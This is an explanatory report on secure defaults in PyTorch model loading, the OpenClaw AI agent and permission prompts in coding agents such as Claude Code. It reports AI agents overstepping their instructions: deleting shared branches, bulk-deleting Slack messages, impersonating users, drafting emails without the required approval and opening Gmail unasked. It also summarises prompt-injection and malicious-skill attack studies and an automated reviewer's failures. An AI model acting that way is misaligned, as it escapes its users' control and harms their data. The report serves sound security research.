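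Sometimes a library's developers make the choice for the user. Flair is a library for analysing text, and one of its models has more than a million downloads. Because Flair's models need functions that aren't on the list, its developers turned off restricted loading inside the library. Someone who loads a model through Flair therefore gets the old, unsafe behaviour without choosing it, and may not know about it. Microsoft's 94% figure shows that most customers keep a safe default when the decision is theirs, but when software is built from many libraries, the developers of any one of them can turn off the default for everyone who uses that library.

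The alternative to restricted loading is a scanner that looks for known dangerous functions. Kellas and colleagues compared two scanners with PyTorch's restricted mode and with their own tool, PickleBall. PickleBall analyzes the source code of a library such as Flair, identifies the functions that library's genuine models need, and allows only those.

| Tool | Malicious models missed, of 84 | Harmless models rejected, of 252 |
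|---|---|---|
| ModelScan (scanner) | 9 | 0 |
| ModelTracer (scanner) | 40 | 0 |
| PyTorch's restricted mode | 0 | 95 |
| PickleBall | 0 | 51 |

The scanners' lists of forbidden actions let some attacks through, while the loaders' lists of approved functions wrongly reject some harmless models, as Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults would predict. Even PickleBall rejects one harmless model in five, which would push some users to switch it off.

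### The flaw in the old restricted mode

In April 2025 a security advisory revealed a flaw, CVE-2025-32434, that let a malicious model run code in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier even when the programmer had turned on restricted mode. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) lists its severity as 9.3 out of 10. PyTorch's documentation had described restricted mode as safe, and GitHub's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* (2025) notes that people used it because they knew the ordinary mode was unsafe.

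Careful programmers, who had read the documentation and chosen the safer option, were therefore the most likely to have a false sense of security. They had to install version 2.6 to get the protection they thought they already had. PyTorch's developers had made restricted loading the default less than three months before the advisory. If they had done so without fixing this flaw, millions of users would have received a protection that didn't work.

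The flaw also shows the difference between restricting a dangerous format and replacing it. A restricted pickle loader still carries out instructions from the file, so its safety depends on every approved function and on the code that blocks the rest. Kellas and colleagues caution that an attacker might combine several approved functions to do harm, although nobody had observed such an attack on models. A safetensors loader carries out no instructions from the file, which gives an attacker far fewer ways to exploit it, though it can still have bugs, as the 2023 audit showed.

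PyTorch's developers have continued to tighten its defaults. One function used to show only a warning before downloading and running code from unfamiliar repositories. According to PyTorch's *pypi torch 2.11.0*, it now asks the user to confirm first, which helps only if users don't approve such requests by habit.

### Experiments with programmers

Experiments can separate the effect of a default from everything else that changed at the same time, which company data can't do. In *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs* (2017), Yasemin Acar and colleagues recruited 256 Python programmers through GitHub, assigned each of them one of five encryption libraries, and asked them to complete common tasks. Some of the libraries come with most of the technical choices already made, while others leave them to the programmer.

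The simpler libraries prevented some insecure choices by not offering them. But participants still struggled with them when the documentation was poor, examples were missing, or the library lacked a feature such as safe key storage. Good documentation helped people using complicated libraries write working code, but it didn't make that code more secure. In about 20% of the working solutions, the participant wrongly believed the code was secure.

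Alena Naiakshina and colleagues found an even starker result when they asked computer science students to write website code for storing passwords. None stored them securely unless the researchers explicitly told them to. That makes it less surprising that an optional setting such as "weights_only" did little for most users before 2025.

Error messages can also change what programmers do. In *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too* (2018), Peter Leo Gorski and colleagues had an encryption library display advice whenever a programmer used it insecurely, with a suggested correction where possible. In an experiment with 53 participants, 73% of those who saw the advice fixed their code. PyTorch's error message appears at a similar moment, when a file has just failed to open, so its wording probably affects how many people approve one function rather than turn off the restrictions altogether.

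These were short exercises with volunteers or students, who may have taken less care than they would with their own products. The researchers also measured how secure the code was, not how often attackers broke into systems.

### Safer files and the number of victims

Pickle was still common in early 2025. Kellas and colleagues found that 44.9% of 16,661 repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads contained pickle files in March. Among the 100 most popular, 29 had only pickle files. People downloaded repositories containing pickle files more than 2.1 billion times a month, and rising.

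That number overstates the danger, because about 1.7 billion of the downloads were from repositories that also had a safetensors version. It could also rise just because more people were using Hugging Face. The count came only two months after the release of PyTorch 2.6, which was too soon to show much effect from the new default.

The largest new language models, including Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1, now come in the safetensors format. But people who adapt these models often also include a pickle file that records the training settings. A user who chose the model because its weights were in a safe format could still run malicious code by opening that file.

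Counts of malicious files don't show that harm has fallen either. Kellas and colleagues cite a study in which the rate of malicious uploads to Hugging Face rose fivefold in a year, and they write that almost all malicious models there use pickle. In April 2025 the security company Protect AI reported that it had scanned 4.47 million versions of models on the site and flagged 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. Many of these issues were probably harmless. For instance, Hugging Face's own scanner flags the popular Flair model, which Kellas and colleagues checked by hand and found benign.

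A higher count of malicious uploads could mean more victims, but it could also mean that attackers are trying harder because fewer attempts succeed, or that scanners have improved. To tell these apart, researchers would need to know how often someone opened a malicious file and whether the code ran. PyTorch's developers could learn part of this by counting how many programs in public code turn off restricted loading.

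So far, the evidence on model files shows that practice has changed and that restricted loading works in tests. It blocked all 84 malicious models in Kellas and colleagues' comparison, so it very likely protects people who use a current version of PyTorch and leave the setting alone. Nobody has published an estimate of how many attacks it has stopped. The evidence for sign-in checks is stronger because Google and Microsoft counted compromised accounts, although they chose the comparisons themselves.

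## OpenClaw's setup wizard, default settings and exposed installations

OpenClaw's developers tightened several settings within about a week in late January 2026, whereas Google and Microsoft took years to change their sign-in defaults. OpenClaw was becoming popular at the time, and security companies were starting to scan the internet for copies that strangers could reach. They found tens of thousands, but their reports disagreed about whether OpenClaw's defaults were to blame.

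### From installation to the first message

João Cruz of the security company Bitsight, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, describes what a new owner met in February 2026. The setup wizard showed a stark warning about the risks, which Cruz thinks most people clicked past. It also asked where the gateway, which handles all connections to the agent, should listen:

- With "loopback", only programs on the same machine can connect.
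- With "LAN", the gateway accepts connections on every network the machine belongs to.
- With "Tailscale", only devices on the owner's private network can connect.

On a laptop behind a home router, choosing "LAN" (local area network) usually lets in only other devices on the home network. A rented cloud server often has its own public address, so the same option can open the gateway to the whole internet, despite its name.

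The wizard now also generates a token, a long random password for the gateway. According to OpenClaw's October 2026 documentation page *Network exposure*, the wizard does this by default even for a loopback gateway, so other programs on the owner's machine need the token too.

Once the owner links a messaging app, strangers may try to message the agent. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, most apps send unknown senders a pairing code and don't process their messages. Group chats must be on an approved list, and someone usually has to mention the agent before it responds. A few workplace channels, such as ClickClack, instead trust everyone in the workspace by default.

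The owner can then run a built-in command, "openclaw security audit", which checks, among other things, whether strangers can trigger the agent, whether the gateway is reachable from outside, and whether other users of the computer can read its files. According to OpenClaw's May 2026 documentation, the automatic repair option is deliberately narrow. It restricts open group chats to approved ones, hides sensitive details in logs and tightens file permissions. The owner has to close an exposed gateway herself, and she can only learn about it from the audit if she knows the command exists.

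### When the settings changed

OpenClaw's code, release notes and successive versions of its documentation give at least approximate dates:

| Setting or tool | Dated evidence |
|---|---|
| An ordinary installation listens only on its own machine | In place by 31 January 2026 |
| A gateway open to other machines needs a token or password to start | Tightened on 26 January |
| Owners can no longer switch authentication off | First release under the name OpenClaw, at the end of January |
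| Security audit command | Available by February |
| The agent runs commands without approval | Documented by May |
| Unknown senders get a pairing code | Recommended in May, documented as the default for most apps by October |
| The wizard generates a token | Documented by October |
| The gateway rejects blank tokens and published examples | Documented by October |

Some of these protections are weaker than they look. In February, Cruz found that the gateway accepted "a" as a token. The October documentation doesn't list short tokens among those the gateway rejects, though the audit command warns about tokens under 24 characters. So a one-letter token may still work, and an owner who never runs the audit wouldn't see that warning. The same documentation again refers to an authentication mode called "none", which suggests the developers have brought it back in some form.

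The developers have also restricted or disabled some settings that bypass security checks. When Cruz opened the control page from another computer, the page showed an error about the insecure connection, along with the name of a setting that would get around it. By May the developers had limited that setting to connections from the same machine. By October a more drastic setting, which had turned off the gateway's check on each new browser, no longer had any effect.

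### Local only or open to everyone

On 9 February 2026 the security-rating company SecurityScorecard reported that OpenClaw accepts connections on all network interfaces by default, according to SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026). But the internet-scanning company Censys wrote in *OpenClaw in the Wild* that the agent listens only locally by default.

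The two companies' statements fit different ways of installing the program. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)*, a third-party analysis, checked the report against OpenClaw's code from early February. Installing OpenClaw from the command line set up a gateway that accepted connections only from the same computer, while the project's file for Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers, set up one that accepted outside connections. SecurityScorecard's statement was therefore wrong for an ordinary installation of that version. However, 78% of the exposed installations SecurityScorecard found were running versions from before the program was named OpenClaw, and those may have had looser settings.

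Containers need the wider setting because "loopback" inside a container means the container itself, so a gateway that listened only there couldn't receive connections even from the owner's browser. OpenClaw's developers still use the wider setting for containers and call it a deliberate exception. It doesn't automatically put the gateway on the internet, because the owner also has to connect one of the host machine's ports to the container, and the gateway won't start without a token or password. But Docker can route traffic around the host's usual firewall rules, so the port may still be reachable after the owner has blocked it in the firewall.

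If ordinary installations listened only locally, many owners must have changed the setting. Cruz thinks they wanted to reach their assistant from anywhere and online influencers encouraged them to put it on a cloud server. Other owners kept the local-only (loopback) setting but placed another web server in front of the gateway to forward visitors. Forwarded connections then appeared to come from the same machine, which could leave the gateway open to anyone. By May the gateway no longer treated connections forwarded by an unrecognized server as local.

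Hosting companies can also override OpenClaw's defaults. A template in E2B's *OpenClaw gateway* turns off the browser checks and opens the gateway to other machines. If the user doesn't supply a token, the template uses one printed in the public instructions. Flair's developers similarly overrode PyTorch's restricted loading.

### Six counts of exposed installations

Several companies counted exposed installations in 2026. The security company Hunt.io published *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026) in early February. SecurityScorecard's highest number comes from a news article that month, *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster*. ClawBeat's *Companies are building with AI* (2026) summarises the latest count, which is from Censys.

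| Date in 2026 | Counted by | Method | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | Web pages titled with either of the agent's first two names | 21,639 |
| 3 February | Hunt.io | Web pages titled with any of its three names | About 17,500 |
| 27 January to 8 February | Bitsight | Daily scans of the default port, counting each installation once | More than 30,000 |
| 9 February | SecurityScorecard | Page icons, security certificates and domain names | 40,214 at 28,663 addresses |
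| February | SecurityScorecard | Probably its live dashboard | More than 135,000 |
| October | Censys | Exposed control panels | More than 54,000 |

Censys and Hunt.io used different databases and search terms, so their numbers don't show whether exposure fell between 31 January and 3 February. Censys' search also left out pages with the name OpenClaw, which was only days old.

The choice of port affects the count even more. Bitsight scanned only port 18789, OpenClaw's default, but just 47.3% of the installations Hunt.io found were on that port. If that share also applied during Bitsight's scan, the 30,000 installations it found would correspond to about 63,000 across all ports. Bitsight's number is also a running total over 13 days, so an installation that was online for one afternoon counts as much as one that ran throughout.

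SecurityScorecard's count of exposed OpenClaw installations more than tripled within a month. The company updates its dashboard every 15 minutes, according to its *How exposed OpenClaw deployments turn agentic AI into an attack surface*. The increase could come from real growth, a broader search, or a running total that includes installations no longer online.

Censys found that most of the exposed installations it saw still required a token. Before the software was first renamed, the University of Hong Kong warned in *Hundreds of Exposed Clawdbot Gateways Leave API Keys and Private Chats Vulnerable* of more than 900 gateways with no authentication. Their owners were in far greater danger than people whose control page was visible but protected by authentication.

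The counts also don't measure harm. SecurityScorecard linked 549 exposed installations to earlier breach activity, but that doesn't show that anyone broke in through OpenClaw. It also flagged 12,812 installations as open to remote takeover. Alongside this figure, SiliconANGLE reports that 63% of deployments were exploitable, but 12,812 is 45% of the 28,663 addresses and 32% of the 40,214 installations.

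### What a before-and-after study would need

To find out whether safer defaults reduced exposure, researchers would need to know the total number of installations. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 owners have an exposed gateway before a change, and 1,500 of 30,000 afterwards. The share of owners exposed has fallen from 10% to 5%, even though the count has risen. OpenClaw's code contained no usage tracking in February, according to the third-party analysis, so even its developers may not know how many people use it. Download counts would give only a rough estimate, because one person can download the program many times.

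The researchers would also have to use the same search terms and ports throughout, and record each installation's version, whether it ran in a container and whether it required a token. They should compare installations made just before a change with those made just after. Old installations often keep their old settings, so counting them together with new ones would hide much of the change's effect.

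Researchers could use the releases from the end of January as a natural test, comparing the share of gateways without authentication among the last versions named Moltbot and the first named OpenClaw. But people who upgraded quickly may have been more careful anyway. Cruz found that Moltbot installations kept increasing after the second name change, and the reason is unclear.

Ideally, the developers would randomly assign new users to different versions of the wizard and ask permission to record the settings they ended up with and any confirmed takeovers.

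### An exposed default at Mage AI

Mage AI, an open-source tool for building data and AI pipelines, had a much clearer problem with its defaults. In May 2026, Microsoft published research showing that the project's official installation package for Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across a cluster of machines, put Mage AI's web page on the internet with no authentication by default. Anyone who found the page could run commands with nearly the same privileges as the cluster's administrator, and Microsoft saw attackers doing so. After Microsoft reported the problem, Mage AI's developers turned on authentication by default.

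Mage AI users could become vulnerable by following the official instructions without changing any settings, whereas users with an ordinary OpenClaw installation usually had to choose a setting that allowed wider access or put another server in front of it. Mage AI's new default should therefore protect new users who keep it, but Microsoft doesn't report how many attacks the change has prevented.

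Microsoft found that kagent, which runs agents on Kubernetes, and its own AutoGen Studio are not exposed to the internet by default, but they also don't require a login by default. If a user exposes either one, it has no login protecting it unless the user adds one. OpenClaw's gateway is safer in this respect because it won't start with internet exposure unless a token or password is set.

Microsoft also examined remote servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. It found that 15% of them allowed access without authentication, in some cases to ticketing systems, personnel systems or private code. The standard supports authentication but doesn't require it, so each server's developer decides whether to use it. The 15% figure is based on signals from Microsoft's cloud security product and may not apply to servers elsewhere.

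### Running commands without approval

OpenClaw's most disputed default is whether the agent must ask its owner before running commands on the host machine. According to the documentation from May, it does not have to. The developers call this "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself" (UX means user experience). According to the February analysis, however, OpenClaw required human confirmation by default. Either the setting changed in between or the analysis was wrong. The analysis includes code to support its statements about the network settings but not this one.

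One can argue that the default is secure because OpenClaw is intended for a single trusted owner who installed it to run commands. The loopback setting, the token and the pairing codes are meant to keep everyone else out. Frequent approval requests could also cause alert fatigue. The developers describe approvals as guardrails for what the owner intends, and recommend a sandbox or a separate machine when she needs a strong boundary.

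An attacker can influence the agent without messaging it or connecting to the gateway. The malicious instruction about the invoices could arrive in an email that the owner asks the agent to read. In group chats, only people on the approved list can give the agent a task, but by default the model also sees quoted messages from people who aren't on the list. The security company Intruder objects that OpenClaw ships without guardrails by design.

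The default command setting also gives broad access, although the developers advise owners to start with "the smallest access that still works" and widen it later. They publish a stricter configuration that owners can copy, which blocks commands and limits file access. This is useful, but it is a short hardening guide, the kind of document that CISA and its partners criticise.

The network settings of an ordinary OpenClaw installation now come fairly close to CISA's definition of secure by default. The command setting probably doesn't meet it, since prompt injection is a common attack on agents and the setting doesn't limit what a successful attack can do. A middle course would be to let the agent work freely in one folder and ask before acting anywhere else.

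### Four agents at their recommended settings

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenClaw and three similar agents, each set up as a typical user would. The other three were IronClaw, a rewrite that puts security first; Nanobot, a deliberately small agent; and NemoClaw, Nvidia's protective wrapper around OpenClaw. The researchers used recommended settings wherever possible, which for Nanobot meant turning on a sandbox that is off by default.

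The researchers wrote 16 attack scenarios, such as reading another user's data, changing the agent's configuration and deleting its logs. Each agent ran on a separate virtual machine, which they reset before every test. A monitoring program in the operating system recorded what the agent did, regardless of what the agent reported. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts.

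| Agent | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks that failed | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| NemoClaw | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| IronClaw | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Nanobot | 7 | 8 | 1 |

The five attacks that a sandbox should stop all worked on OpenClaw, which doesn't use a sandbox by default. One of the five worked on IronClaw, one on NemoClaw and none on Nanobot. OpenClaw's security audit scans for dangerous code, but the scan missed simple variations of the code it was meant to detect.

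OpenClaw's score of 16 out of 16 needs qualifying, because in 11 of the scenarios the attacker can already message the agent. OpenClaw's developers don't promise to protect an owner from such people, and the pairing code should keep strangers from gaining that access. The other five scenarios involve a malicious skill, which pairing codes don't protect against.

The choice of language model also made a big difference for OpenClaw. All 16 attacks succeeded with Qwen3.5, the open-weight model used in the main tests, but only 11 did with Gemini 2.5 Pro and five with GPT-5.5. Pirch and colleagues conclude that the choice of model had little effect on a substantial part of the attacks, which seems to understate the difference for OpenClaw. They didn't adapt their prompts to get past OpenClaw's refusals, so a determined attacker would probably do better. Their argument that an owner shouldn't have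 to rely on the model to refuse still holds, especially because she can switch to a weaker model at any time.

### Ordinary settings with harmful results

A safe initial configuration can become unsafe as the owner personalises the agent. OpenClaw keeps its personality, its memory and a list of regular tasks in text files, which it adds to the model's instructions. *CONTRA* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, July 2026) examined whether harmless-looking changes to these files could lead an agent to do harm with no attacker involved.

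They had a model propose harmful actions for each of the 473 most downloaded skills on ClawHub, and kept 1,590 of at least moderate severity. For a skill that controls loudspeakers, one action was raising the volume to unsafe levels. For each action, an AI system started from the files of a fresh OpenClaw installation and tried up to 125 variations. It wasn't allowed to request the harmful action directly or use manipulative tricks. The agent worked with simulated tools, so no real messages or files were at risk, and another model judged the outcome. Actions that the simulated owner had explicitly approved were not meant to count.

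In 39.2% of cases, the search found a configuration that produced the harmful action. It succeeded with at least one harmful action for 75.1% of the skills. The successful configurations changed 2.5 files on average, and a separate AI judge rated 91.8% of them as benign.

These percentages measure how often a determined search finds at least one bad configuration. Most owners' settings may be nothing like that configuration, so the percentages can't be read as the chance that an owner's agent will misbehave. The 75.1% follows largely from the 39.2%. If each action had a 39.2% chance of success, independent of the others, and skills averaged 3.4 actions, about 81% of skills would have at least one success. The main tests used a fairly small open model, Gemma 4 31B, and stronger models may behave differently.

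"Benign" is also too generous a label for some of the configurations. In one test with a skill for the workplace chat app Slack, the altered files scheduled regular clean-ups and discouraged the agent from asking first, and the agent deleted messages in bulk. An owner who writes such instructions has partly removed a safeguard herself. But in another Slack test, the agent impersonated a user in public channels even though its configuration files were unchanged.

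Of the successful configurations, 68.7% involved a change to the list of regular tasks. The agent works through this list without a new request, and Nöther and colleagues found it reluctant to ask the owner for confirmation. A default rule, enforced outside the model, might help by blocking scheduled tasks from deleting or sending anything in bulk without approval, but the study didn't test any defences.

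### A trial with ten non-technical users

OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, has warned that "Most non-techies should not install this." Many do anyway, so it matters whether they can follow security guidance. Zheng, Tan and Lin (2026), in *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users*, tested this with Aegis4All, a skill they wrote. It scans an installation, scores it out of 100, adds safety rules to the agent's instructions, and offers step-by-step guides for fixing the remaining problems.

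Ten people without programming or system administration experience tried it. All completed the scan and fixed at least one problem, and six completed all the recommended fixes. The average score rose from 67.75 to 83.30. The guides were the main obstacle. Six of the seven participants who understood them finished all the fixes, while none of the three who found them confusing did. Participants' confidence in configuring the agent rose from 2.4 to 2.9 on a five-point scale, still the lowest of the eight items in the questionnaire.

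The study had no control group, so it doesn't show that Aegis4All works better than OpenClaw's own audit command or a plain checklist. Zheng and colleagues also measured improvement with their own tool's score. In a separate test, the tool failed two machines for having no written rule about direct messages, although according to OpenClaw's documentation, most apps prompt strangers for a pairing code by default. Some of the gain may therefore come from writing down settings that were already in force.

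The participants were repairing an installation rather than setting one up. Apparently no one has published a test of whether non-technical people who go through OpenClaw's wizard end up with safe settings. In a simple test, researchers could give new users a laptop or a cloud server, ask them to make the agent reachable from their phone, and record how many leave the gateway open to the internet.

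## Permission prompts in coding and computer-use agents

OpenClaw runs commands without asking its owner by default. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could originally read files freely but by default needed the user's approval to change a file, run most commands or use the network. In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default for new sessions on most of its subscription plans so that a second AI model gives approval instead of the user. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users had been approving 97% of requests, many of them probably by reflex.

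### One deletion under five designs

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to tidy up a website project. The project includes a folder named "old-site", which holds the only copy of some photographs. The agent decides that the folder is clutter and prepares a command to delete it permanently. What happens next depends on the permission design:

| Design | What the user sees | What the software blocks | What a mistaken approval costs |
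|---|---|---|---|
| Ask every time | The command, with a choice to allow or deny it | The deletion, until she answers | This folder |
| Allow list of commands that need no approval | Nothing, if a saved rule covers deletion | Only what she has put on a separate deny list | This folder, and whatever later commands delete under the same rule |
| Permission limited to a task or folder | A request only if the deletion falls outside the limit | Deletions outside the limit | Anything the limit covers |
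| Automated review | Usually nothing | Deletions that a second model judges she didn't authorise | This folder, if the second model wrongly approves |
| Sandbox around the project | Nothing | Deletions outside the project | Anything covered by an exception she grants |

A recent backup would make most of these mistakes cheap, whatever the design.

Allow lists tend to grow. The security company UpGuard (2026) describes how Claude Code, when a user keeps approving similar actions, offers to save a rule so that it doesn't have to ask again. The rule has to cover later commands that differ slightly, so it often allows a command with any target. A user who is tired of approving the deletion of temporary files may end up allowing the agent to delete any file.

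A limited permission avoids this by tying the approval to a purpose. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes a prototype, ConLeash, in which the user states a limit in ordinary language and the software applies it to whatever the agent attempts. "Only delete files in the cache folder" would save the photographs if the software interpreted the sentence correctly.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how its automated review works:

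1. Harmless actions such as searching files go ahead without review, as do edits to files inside the project and commands covered by the user's narrower allow rules.
2. Everything else goes to the reviewing model, including other shell commands. This model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving.
3. A quick first pass answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. Only the actions it flags get a slower second pass, in which the model reasons about them.
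4. If the second pass also blocks the action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to decide.

"Tidy up" doesn't clearly authorise permanent deletion, so the reviewing model should block the command. In a similar case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a program), and the agent tried to delete the ones on a shared server.

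The sandbox is the strongest of the five barriers, but it doesn't protect "old-site" in this example, because Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent change anything inside the project. It would have protected a folder outside the project. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, the user can share a folder so that the agent can read and write files there but not delete them, which fits this case better.

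### What the settings promise

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested whether agents do what their permission settings suggest. In May and June 2026, they granted permissions to each of five commercial agents, gave it tasks, and then revoked the permissions.

The Claude chatbot offered three settings for each tool: "Always allow", "Blocked" and "Needs approval". Claude created an email draft without asking even when the tool was set to "Needs approval", and the request appeared in the browser's log as needing no approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic. An unsent draft does little harm, but a user who wanted to approve every draft could be sure of preventing unapproved ones only by blocking the tool.

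In Claude Cowork, a user who had let a session delete files in a folder couldn't withdraw that permission within the app. Cowork's warning suggested that starting a new task would end the permission. The new task did start without it, but the old session stayed in the app's history and could still delete files if the user reopened it weeks later.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had a clearly labelled automated reviewer, but it was off by default and users could only turn it on for all tools at once. ChatGPT asked about every action its permissions covered and offered no way to approve anything in advance. Its agent mode, which controls a browser on a remote machine, had no permission settings and opened Gmail without asking.

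All five products are closed-source, so Michael and Roesner had to infer the rules from the products' behaviour, and the companies may have changed them since. Published code would help. For example, Anthropic has published the code of Claude Code's sandbox, so outsiders can read how the sandbox enforces its boundary.

Michael and Roesner also reviewed 21 systems proposed by researchers and developers. They looked for three qualities: little work for the user, precisely defined rules, and enforcement that doesn't depend on an AI model's judgement. None fully had all three, and only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

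### Browser warnings and habituation

Security researchers worried about reflexive approval long before agents existed. Early laboratory studies suggested that people ignore browser security warnings. Akhawe and Felt's *Alice in Warningland* (2013) draws on 25.4 million such warnings that Chrome and Firefox showed to real users in May and June 2013.

Most people heeded the most serious browser security warnings. Firefox users clicked through 7% of warnings about malicious software and 9% of those about fake login pages, while Chrome users clicked through 23% and 18%. People ignored certificate warnings, which appear when the browser can't confirm a website's identity, much more often. Firefox users clicked through 33% of them and Chrome users 70%.

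Habituation is one possible reason for Chrome's 70% click-through rate. Firefox remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome repeated the warning at every visit, so Chrome users may have seen more warnings and paid less attention to each. But repeating warnings can also raise the rate without any change in users' behavior. If a user turns back from one site and visits another nine times despite the warning, Firefox shows her two warnings and she clicks through one, or 50%. Chrome shows her ten and she clicks through nine, or 90%.

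The most common certificate error in Chrome accounted for 56% of certificate warnings and was also the one users ignored most, clicking through 82% of the time. Expired certificates accounted for 18% of the warnings, and users clicked through those 57% of the time. Akhawe and Felt take this as evidence that people pay less attention to frequent warnings, though an expired certificate may also surprise people more because the site used to work.

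The accuracy of warnings probably matters as much as their frequency. Nearly all the malware warnings were correct, whereas many certificate warnings came from harmless mistakes by website owners. A coding agent's permission requests are more like the certificate warnings, since most of them concern safe commands.

### Approval rates in Claude Code

Anthropic reported that users approved about 93% of permission prompts in the spring of 2026 and 97% in August. If 97% of requests are harmless, a user who reads every word will also approve 97%, so these rates don't show that users are careless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, so they are willing to say no, but they have more reasons to disagree with a plan than with a routine command.

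Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to find out whether people notice danger. The testers used Claude Code on practice projects, and partway through each session the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run even if approved. The testers rejected the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode, the automated reviewer, blocked 89% of the same commands.

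Adding human review to auto mode would have stopped barely more commands than auto mode alone. Auto mode blocked 937 of the commands, and the testers caught only six of those it let through, so together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%.

The study also contains the most direct evidence that people become habituated to agents' permission requests. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when each tester would see the dangerous command. If it didn't, the testers who saw it late may have differed from the rest, for example by working faster.

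The 13.6% may well be too low for people working on their own computers, because the testers had nothing of their own to lose. Akhawe and Felt describe an earlier laboratory study of browser warnings in which more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them to click through, because they felt safe or wanted to finish the task. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to make auto mode the default.

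Anthropic also studied real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This difference is in the same direction as the experiment's, but it is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm.

Auto mode also makes mistakes. In an earlier test on 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped its instructions, auto mode missed 17%, or about nine. It usually identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. In the folder example, it might treat "tidy up" as permission to delete the photographs. The second pass is partly responsible, because the first pass alone missed only 6.6%. But the first pass alone also blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, which would soon drive users away. The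 two passes together blocked only 0.4%.

Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who actually checks every action, and it still recommends reviewing high-stakes changes manually.

### Supervising an agent on manipulative pages

Instead of approving each request, a user can watch the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on websites with dark patterns, which are designs that push people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box agreeing to share the user's data.

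Twenty-two people each went through 16 tasks on imitation shopping, social media and video sites. Each task contained one dark pattern. Participants did eight tasks alone and, for the other eight, watched a recording of Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, doing the work. They could pause the recording, let it continue as a sign of approval, or skip the task if they disagreed with the agent.

People supervising Operator generally did better than people working alone. They avoided the ticked box 80% of the time, compared with 33% for those working alone, and avoided being caught by a confusingly worded question 82% of the time, compared with 45%. Tang and colleagues write that supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their table shows better results in ten, no difference in four and worse results in two. Only about 11 people did each task under each condition, so the two declines could easily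 be due to chance.

Much of this success was due to Operator itself. In an earlier test without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the dark patterns and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Supervised participants did worst on those same five, where Operator would normally leave the decision to a person. They avoided needless account registration only 25% of the time and hidden information 33% of the time, compared with at least 90% on each of the other 11 tasks.

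Supervision also caused new errors. Participants concentrated on what the agent was doing and missed the rest of the page. One said that after the agent had picked a product, "I did not even see other ones." Participants reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of cases when supervising and 59% when working alone. Eight had trouble following the agent's written plan and its actions at the same time, and 13 had to guess why it had made a choice.

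Participants noticed fewer dark patterns but avoided more of them, partly because they often stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions. Stopping is a reasonable precaution, but it leaves the task unfinished.

### Rules set in advance

If people approve too much in the moment, they might do better by setting rules beforehand. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared three designs with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each participant supervised the same simulated day, in which an assistant took 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as permanently deleting an old work timesheet.

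| Design | Average number of requests | Unrequested actions blocked | Approved the deletion when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 12 of 34 |
| Automated review, with doubtful actions sent to the user | 10.0 | 53.9% | 16 of 44 |
| User's own rules for spending, sending, deleting and private data | 10.9 | 39.6% | 17 of 29 |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the least. For each of the four categories they could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. This postponed most decisions, and when prompted later, these participants approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel protected already, but Yan didn't test the reason.

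The comparison has some weaknesses. Yan assigned people at random at first but later recruited more people only for the group with rules. The difference between that group and the one with automated review wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The automated reviewer in this experiment correctly sent all seven unrequested actions to users, who approved them 46% of the time. An accurate reviewer may therefore achieve little if it only refers actions to a person. Claude Code's auto mode instead usually blocks such an action and has the agent try something else.

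Yan's results also suggest that people don't automatically read more carefully when they get fewer requests. Participants who saw 10 requests were no stricter than those who saw 18. But both groups spent only about two minutes on these decisions, which is probably too short for fatigue to set in.

Developers seem readier to give standing permission than to forbid actions. UpGuard collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files from public GitHub projects. On 16 January 2026, it reported that 22.2% let Claude delete files without asking, and 19.7% let it send changes to an online repository. Only 1.1% contained any rule forbidding something.

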